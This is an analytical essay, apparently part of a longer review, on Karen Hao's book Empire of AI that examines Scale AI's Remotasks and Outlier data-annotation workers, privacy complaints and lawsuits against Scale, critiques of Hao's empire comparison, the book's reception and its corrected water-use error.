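Much of the news about Scale's workers since *Empire of AI* came out has been about Outlier. More than 900,000 freelancers use it, according to the Reuters report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026). That is nearly four times the *Forbes* figure for Remotasks, although either number could include many inactive accounts.

Outlier pays much better than Remotasks did in Kenya or Venezuela, but it has some of the same problems. John, the British worker interviewed by AlgorithmWatch, did 12 hours of unpaid training and 36 hours of paid work, which averages $11.25 an hour at his starting rate of $15. Work can also run out. Mushro quotes a post on Outlier's Spanish-language message board asking whether any projects were active, because everything seemed to have stopped. A later article excerpted by Longreads predicts that any given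 job in this field will last only until machines can imitate it. If so, the cycle Hao describes in successive countries could also happen across professions.

Workers' locations still matter enough that people trade accounts based in other countries. In AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, a reporter joined a WhatsApp group called "Remotask Accounts". Its administrator, who had a Kenyan phone number, claimed to have verified Outlier accounts based in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. Someone else with a Kenyan number wanted a person in Spain to open an account for him. There was no sign that Remotasks was connected to the group. Some of the Kenyans whom Scale shut out in 2024 may therefore still be working for it under other people's names.

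This trade gives Scale a reason to check who is working, but the European privacy group noyb argues that the company goes much too far. In October 2026 noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow people as they work, recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, and that Outlier repeats invasive identity checks without explanation. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports a further allegation that tracking code from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran during the work.

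Scale has responded that it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) noted that regulators had not established any wrongdoing by 3 November. Most of this goes beyond what Hao investigated. But noyb has also asked regulators to examine how Outlier assigns tasks, which could answer a question that troubled Winnie and many others, who never knew when work would come.

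Scale's ownership has changed more than its workers' complaints have. Hao portrays Scale as a middleman serving many rival AI companies. One of those customers, Meta, invested in Scale in 2025 and now owns 49 per cent of it. Reuters still listed OpenAI and Google among Outlier's clients in October 2026.

In the United States, a former worker sued Scale in December 2024, alleging wage theft and misclassification, according to Slashdot's *San Francisco Unicorn 'Scale AI' Accused of Wage Theft*. Mushro quotes from another complaint, a proposed class action whose lead plaintiff, Schuster, alleges having had to mark prompts and images about suicide, child abuse and bestiality as safe or unsafe. The claims in both complaints are allegations, not court findings, but if Schuster's are true, Scale's workers faced some of the same kind of material that Hao describes at Sama.

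### Organising in Kenya

Kenyan annotators had long helped one another informally, using WhatsApp groups to spread the word about good tasks. Victor also held video calls to show others how to do new ones. In early 2023 someone posted a *Time* story in one of his groups about Sama's pay for work on ChatGPT, and members were angry that such profitable companies paid so little. Joe tried to build an alternative by renting an office in Nairobi and looking for annotation contracts himself, but the work came so irregularly that he was soon down to one full-time employee.

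According to AFP, the Data Labelers Association was considering legal action in 2025. Such action could still recover wages that Remotasks may owe, but it would give Kenyan workers little leverage over future rates because the company has already closed their accounts.

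## The empire argument and how the book was received

Hao uses Remotasks as evidence for her larger claim that leading AI companies gain wealth and power much as colonial empires did. In a passage of the book reproduced on the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao* page, she calls empire the only metaphor she has found that captures what these companies are. IE University's *How AI Companies Became Empires* describes the parallel as a structural comparison, which is a stronger claim because the companies and empires then have to match part by part.

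### The four features of empire

In January 2026 Hao listed four parallels between AI companies and empires for The Intercept. AI companies take resources they don't own, such as artists' work and people's private photographs. They exploit labour, she said, citing the annotators in Kenya and Venezuela. They control knowledge by employing or funding most AI researchers and suppressing inconvenient findings. They also claim a moral duty to win a race against a worse rival. For OpenAI that rival was once Google, and for Silicon Valley it is now usually China.

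The Remotasks evidence supports Hao's claim about labour but has little bearing on the other three. Scale kept its clients' names from workers, but Hao's claim about knowledge concerns scientific research. Scale also presented Remotasks Plus as help for Venezuelans in a crisis. This faintly resembles an empire's claim to be improving the people it rules, but many ordinary employers also describe low-paid jobs as helping the people who do them.

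Ideology is the hardest part of Hao's argument to support with Remotasks. She told Scientific American that colonialism is "the fusion of capitalism and ideology". She means a faith that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across all mental abilities, will solve humanity's problems. In her view, companies use that promise to excuse present harm. But much of the work in the 2022 article was for self-driving cars, and companies had reason to want cheap lidar labels whether or not they believed in AGI.

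The Sama case is better evidence of a company justifying harmful, badly paid work by its mission. When Hao reported on Sama's Kenyan workers for the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI sent a comment that, as she recalled it to Hendrix, called the work necessary to its mission of benefiting humanity. The 2022 article contains no such statement from Scale.

Hao also sees ideology in the pay gap. She told Hendrix there was no clear reason, other than a belief in hierarchy, to pay researchers millions and someone like Okinyi about $2 an hour. In the Pulitzer Center version of the article, Simala Leonard, a Nairobi computer science student who had worked on Remotasks, called the pay "totally unfair" because models cannot predict properly without good labels. Both are right that the work is essential, but essential work can still pay little when many people can do it and have few other offers. Scarcity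 could explain much of the gap without any belief in superiority, though it would not make the gap fair.

### One empire or several

In 2022 Hao applied the comparison to the industry as a whole, but in the book she treats each company as its own empire. She told Hendrix that the British, French and Dutch empires each claimed to be better than the others and used that claim to justify plunder. OpenAI likewise presented itself as the good alternative to Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, which in her account turned the pursuit of AGI into a race.

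Scale is hard to place in this version because it sold data to several of the rivals, as well as to carmakers, so it looks more like a supplier to empires than an empire itself. Having so many clients also makes it harder to say who was responsible for how the workers were treated. With Sama, Hao can trace a contract from OpenAI to the people who read the texts. But Remotasks workers usually didn't know who the client was, so their testimony can show what Scale did but rarely what OpenAI or anyone else asked for.

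Her main historical example is the British East India Company. As she told Hendrix, it began by trading in India, turned economic leverage into political leverage, and eventually ruled with the backing of the British crown. The state later took over the company, and India became a colony. Hao sees a similar alliance forming between AI companies and the US government, which she regards as an empire in its own right.

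Remotasks matches only the beginning of that story. Scale had economic leverage over people with few alternatives and could cut their rates or close their accounts. Nothing in the reporting suggests it gained power over the Venezuelan or Kenyan state. The East India Company stayed in India to govern, whereas Scale withdrew from Kenya.

Klein's "disaster capitalism" fits Venezuela better than the colonial comparison does, since Scale could profit from the crash without causing it or governing anyone. The 2022 article cites experts who liken data work to empires that left vulnerable countries poorer. That part of the comparison lacks support in Venezuela, because annotation brought in dollars and the Remotasks evidence does not show that it made the country as a whole worse off.

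### Whether the labour is a choice

Hao told Democracy Now! that the book is a critique of Silicon Valley's "scale-at-all-costs" approach, which is only one way of developing AI. According to Deck, OpenAI relied on the finding that models improve predictably with more data, more computing power and greater size, so it gathered as much of the internet as it could instead of assembling a smaller, cleaner collection. A model trained on that data can reproduce the worst of it, so the company needs people to filter and correct its output. The head of Appen told Hao that when the inputs are "the entire corpus of humanity", you have to control the outputs.

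Hao concludes that companies could avoid much of this labour by building smaller models for particular jobs. In her interview with The Intercept, she compared AI to transport, saying that the industry advertises the benefits of bicycles while building rockets. Her preferred example of a bicycle is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It needed relatively few computer chips, and its developers won a Nobel Prize.

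This explains Sama's work well, and some of Winnie's, but not lidar annotation. Software that recognises pedestrians is the kind of specialised system Hao recommends, yet carmakers needed millions of labels for it, and Scale turned to poorly paid Venezuelans to make them. Moving to smaller models might spare people like Okinyi from reading descriptions of child abuse, but it would not by itself raise pay on Remotasks.

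Hao traces the choice further back, to the contest between rule-based AI, which follows hand-written rules, and neural networks, which learn patterns from examples. She argues that neural networks won partly because they suited wealthy funders, who could turn them into products quickly. Neon Vagabond replies that rule-based systems failed because nobody knew how to write down most human knowledge as rules, and that such systems were of little use to anyone. Hao's own example of IBM, which spent more than $4 billion on its Watson system before giving up, lends this reply some support. But the reply doesn't answer her objection to scale, because a company can use neural networks without building the largest ones possible.

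Hao's remedies would redistribute knowledge, resources and influence. Khurana's *The New Colonialism* summarises them as public and philanthropic money for independent research, disclosure and oversight of AI models, stronger labour protections, and broad public education about how AI works. Hao's example of a better kind of AI is a project to revive te reo Māori, the Māori language of New Zealand, with the community's consent. For annotators, the labour protections would matter most. Disclosure could also help if it covered suppliers, because workers might learn whose models they were training.

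In *Too early to tell*, the sociologist Tibor Dessewffy finds these proposals hard to dispute as ideals but doubts that they amount to a plan of action. He argues that if power is as concentrated as Hao says, the companies that hold it can resist the reforms. The Remotasks case partly supports his argument, since Scale threatened protesters with bans and could recruit workers elsewhere.

Employers with better intentions had not solved the problem either. Milagros Miceli, a researcher in Berlin who studied two annotation companies that marketed themselves as ethical, told Hao and Hernández that such a firm might improve "the lives of 50 workers". To compete on price, these firms also hired refugees and others with few options, and some cut wages during the pandemic.

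### Reviews, awards and Altman's criticism

Most reviewers admired the book. In the *New York Times*, the law professor Tim Wu called it "a corrective to tech journalism that rarely leaves Silicon Valley", as quoted by Hendrix. Hao's website, which promotes the book and so naturally leaves out reviewers' reservations, quotes Benjamin Wallace-Wells of the *New Yorker*. He found her persuasive in arguing that the public should worry less about whether AI is sentient and more about labour and the environment. The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* reviewed it alongside another book on the same subject and called both excellent. Transformer's *Book Review*, also of two books, was cooler and said they unmasked Altman and OpenAI "to varying degrees of success".

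Reviewers who wrote about the workers said little about Scale. Deck, in *The Nation*, named it once, as the leading company in the business, and wrote mostly about Okinyi, who earned less than $13 a day, when he discussed labour. He found the empire argument compelling but thought it often receded behind boardroom drama. He also noted that Hao spends little time on earlier technology companies, such as Facebook, that expanded worldwide in similar ways.

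Daily Maverick's review discusses Kenya and Venezuela at length but doesn't mention Scale or Remotasks. It accepts the colonial comparison and adds a South African example from the book, in which facial recognition companies competed to collect images of black faces after critics showed that their products worked poorly on darker skin.

Socialist reviewers welcomed the book as support for organising. Khurana, a member of the Democratic Socialists of America, concludes from the workers' consistent stories that exploitation in the industry is systemic. But Hao chose her cases to illustrate exploitation, so their consistency is weaker evidence than Khurana suggests. Khurana mentions Scale only in a list of companies whose insiders Hao interviewed. In Jacobin's *Sam Altman's AI Empire Relies on Brutal Labor Exploitation* (2025), Ben Wray praises Hao for focusing on present harms instead of speculation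 about future AI.

The book won the 2025 National Book Critics Circle Award for Nonfiction and, in 2026, the New York Public Library's Helen Bernstein Book Award for Excellence in Journalism. Both awards were for the whole book, most of which is about OpenAI.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticised the book on social media. He had declined to speak to Hao, and Deck reports that OpenAI's communications team withdrew an invitation for her to interview employees at its headquarters. The company had refused to talk to her for three years after she published a critical profile of it. Altman's criticism has little bearing on the Remotasks chapter, since Scale ran the platform.

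### Better than the alternatives?

Mike Volpi, whose firm had just invested in Scale, defended the work in Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley's latest unicorn is run by a 22-year-old* (2019). He compared it favourably with pulling a rickshaw and added, "You're paid better, and it's not as stressful to your body." Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, told Bloomberg that the company's workers earned more than 60 to 70 per cent of people in their area, but he would not say which countries they lived in or what they were paid.

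Workers' choices give Volpi's argument some support, though he had an interest in the answer. Joe roughly quadrupled his pay by moving to Remotasks, Winnie wanted her chatbot projects back, and Fuentes was grateful to Appen. The closure in Kenya hurt people because they had valued the income. Dessewffy argues that data work in Venezuela "cannot be described simply as exploitation", since it gave people in a collapsed economy a limited but real way to help themselves. If higher standards led clients to buy fewer labels, some of these people could lose the work.

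The comparison with other local jobs justifies offering the work, but not undercounting hours or withholding money already earned, which breach the terms workers accepted. Wang's percentile is also a poor measure of decent pay in a crisis. When hyperinflation destroys the value of local salaries, a few dollars can put someone near the top of the local scale and still not be enough to feed their family. His figure dates from 2019 and is hard to reconcile with the later finding that many Remotasks workers in the Philippines earned less than the minimum wage.

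### Voluntary contracts and ordinary capitalism

Annotators signed up for Remotasks and could leave, whereas colonial subjects lived under rulers who had taken their land and could use force against them. Hao's definition of empire includes subjugation and the invasion of sovereignty, and Scale did neither. On this view, the comparison makes low wages sound like conquest and makes the word "empire" less useful for describing actual empires.

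Hao can answer that the East India Company also began with trade, and that consent means less when a country's economy has collapsed. Misleading advertisements weaken that consent further. These points show that a contract can be unfair, but that is far from enough to establish an empire. Dessewffy thinks the AI industry sometimes worsened the unequal world economy it entered but did not create it. He wonders whether "empire" is just a more dramatic name for digital capitalism. Speak Out Socialists' *Book Review* likewise describes companies as doing what all capitalists must do to stay in business.

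A simpler explanation than empire is enough for Remotasks. A company bought labour where it was cheap and used its control of the platform to keep costs down. Workers' complaints about pay are just as serious whether or not this is called an empire.

### Reused reporting and the water error

*Stetson's review of Empire of AI*, on Goodreads, dismisses the book as "a sloppy assembly of previously written journalistic pieces". The complaint about reuse is fair for the Remotasks material, much of which Hao had published in 2022. Reporters often build books from their articles, and she added Winnie's story and the closure in Kenya. Still, the article and the book are not independent confirmations of the same events. Matt Park's replies for Scale also date from 2022, so he was not responding to what Hao added later, including her claim that the company had a method of profiting from crises.

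The book's best-known error concerns water. Hao wrote that a data centre Google proposed in Cerrillos, outside Santiago in Chile, could use more than 1,000 times as much water as the local community. In November 2025 Andy Masley, who runs the group Effective Altruism DC, questioned the figure. Hao and a Chilean colleague went back to the government agency behind it and found that the agency's document had labelled the community's water use in litres instead of cubic metres, which made it look 1,000 times too small.

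Hao acknowledged the mistake and issued a correction saying that the data centre could use more water than the town's population. She also changed "water consumption" to "water use" in her account of a study of AI's total demand, because "consumption" covers only water that evaporates, while "use" includes water that flows out again. She had already repeated the wrong comparison to Hendrix in May.

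The error does not undermine the accounts of Remotasks, which rest on interviews, screenshots and the magazine's own test of the platform. The basic pay figure could not be wrong by that much, because Scale itself supplied the average of about 90 cents an hour. But the checks on the book did miss an implausible number from a single document, so the reported fall in Venezuelan earnings from $40 a week to less than $6 is worth checking against records of what Scale paid.
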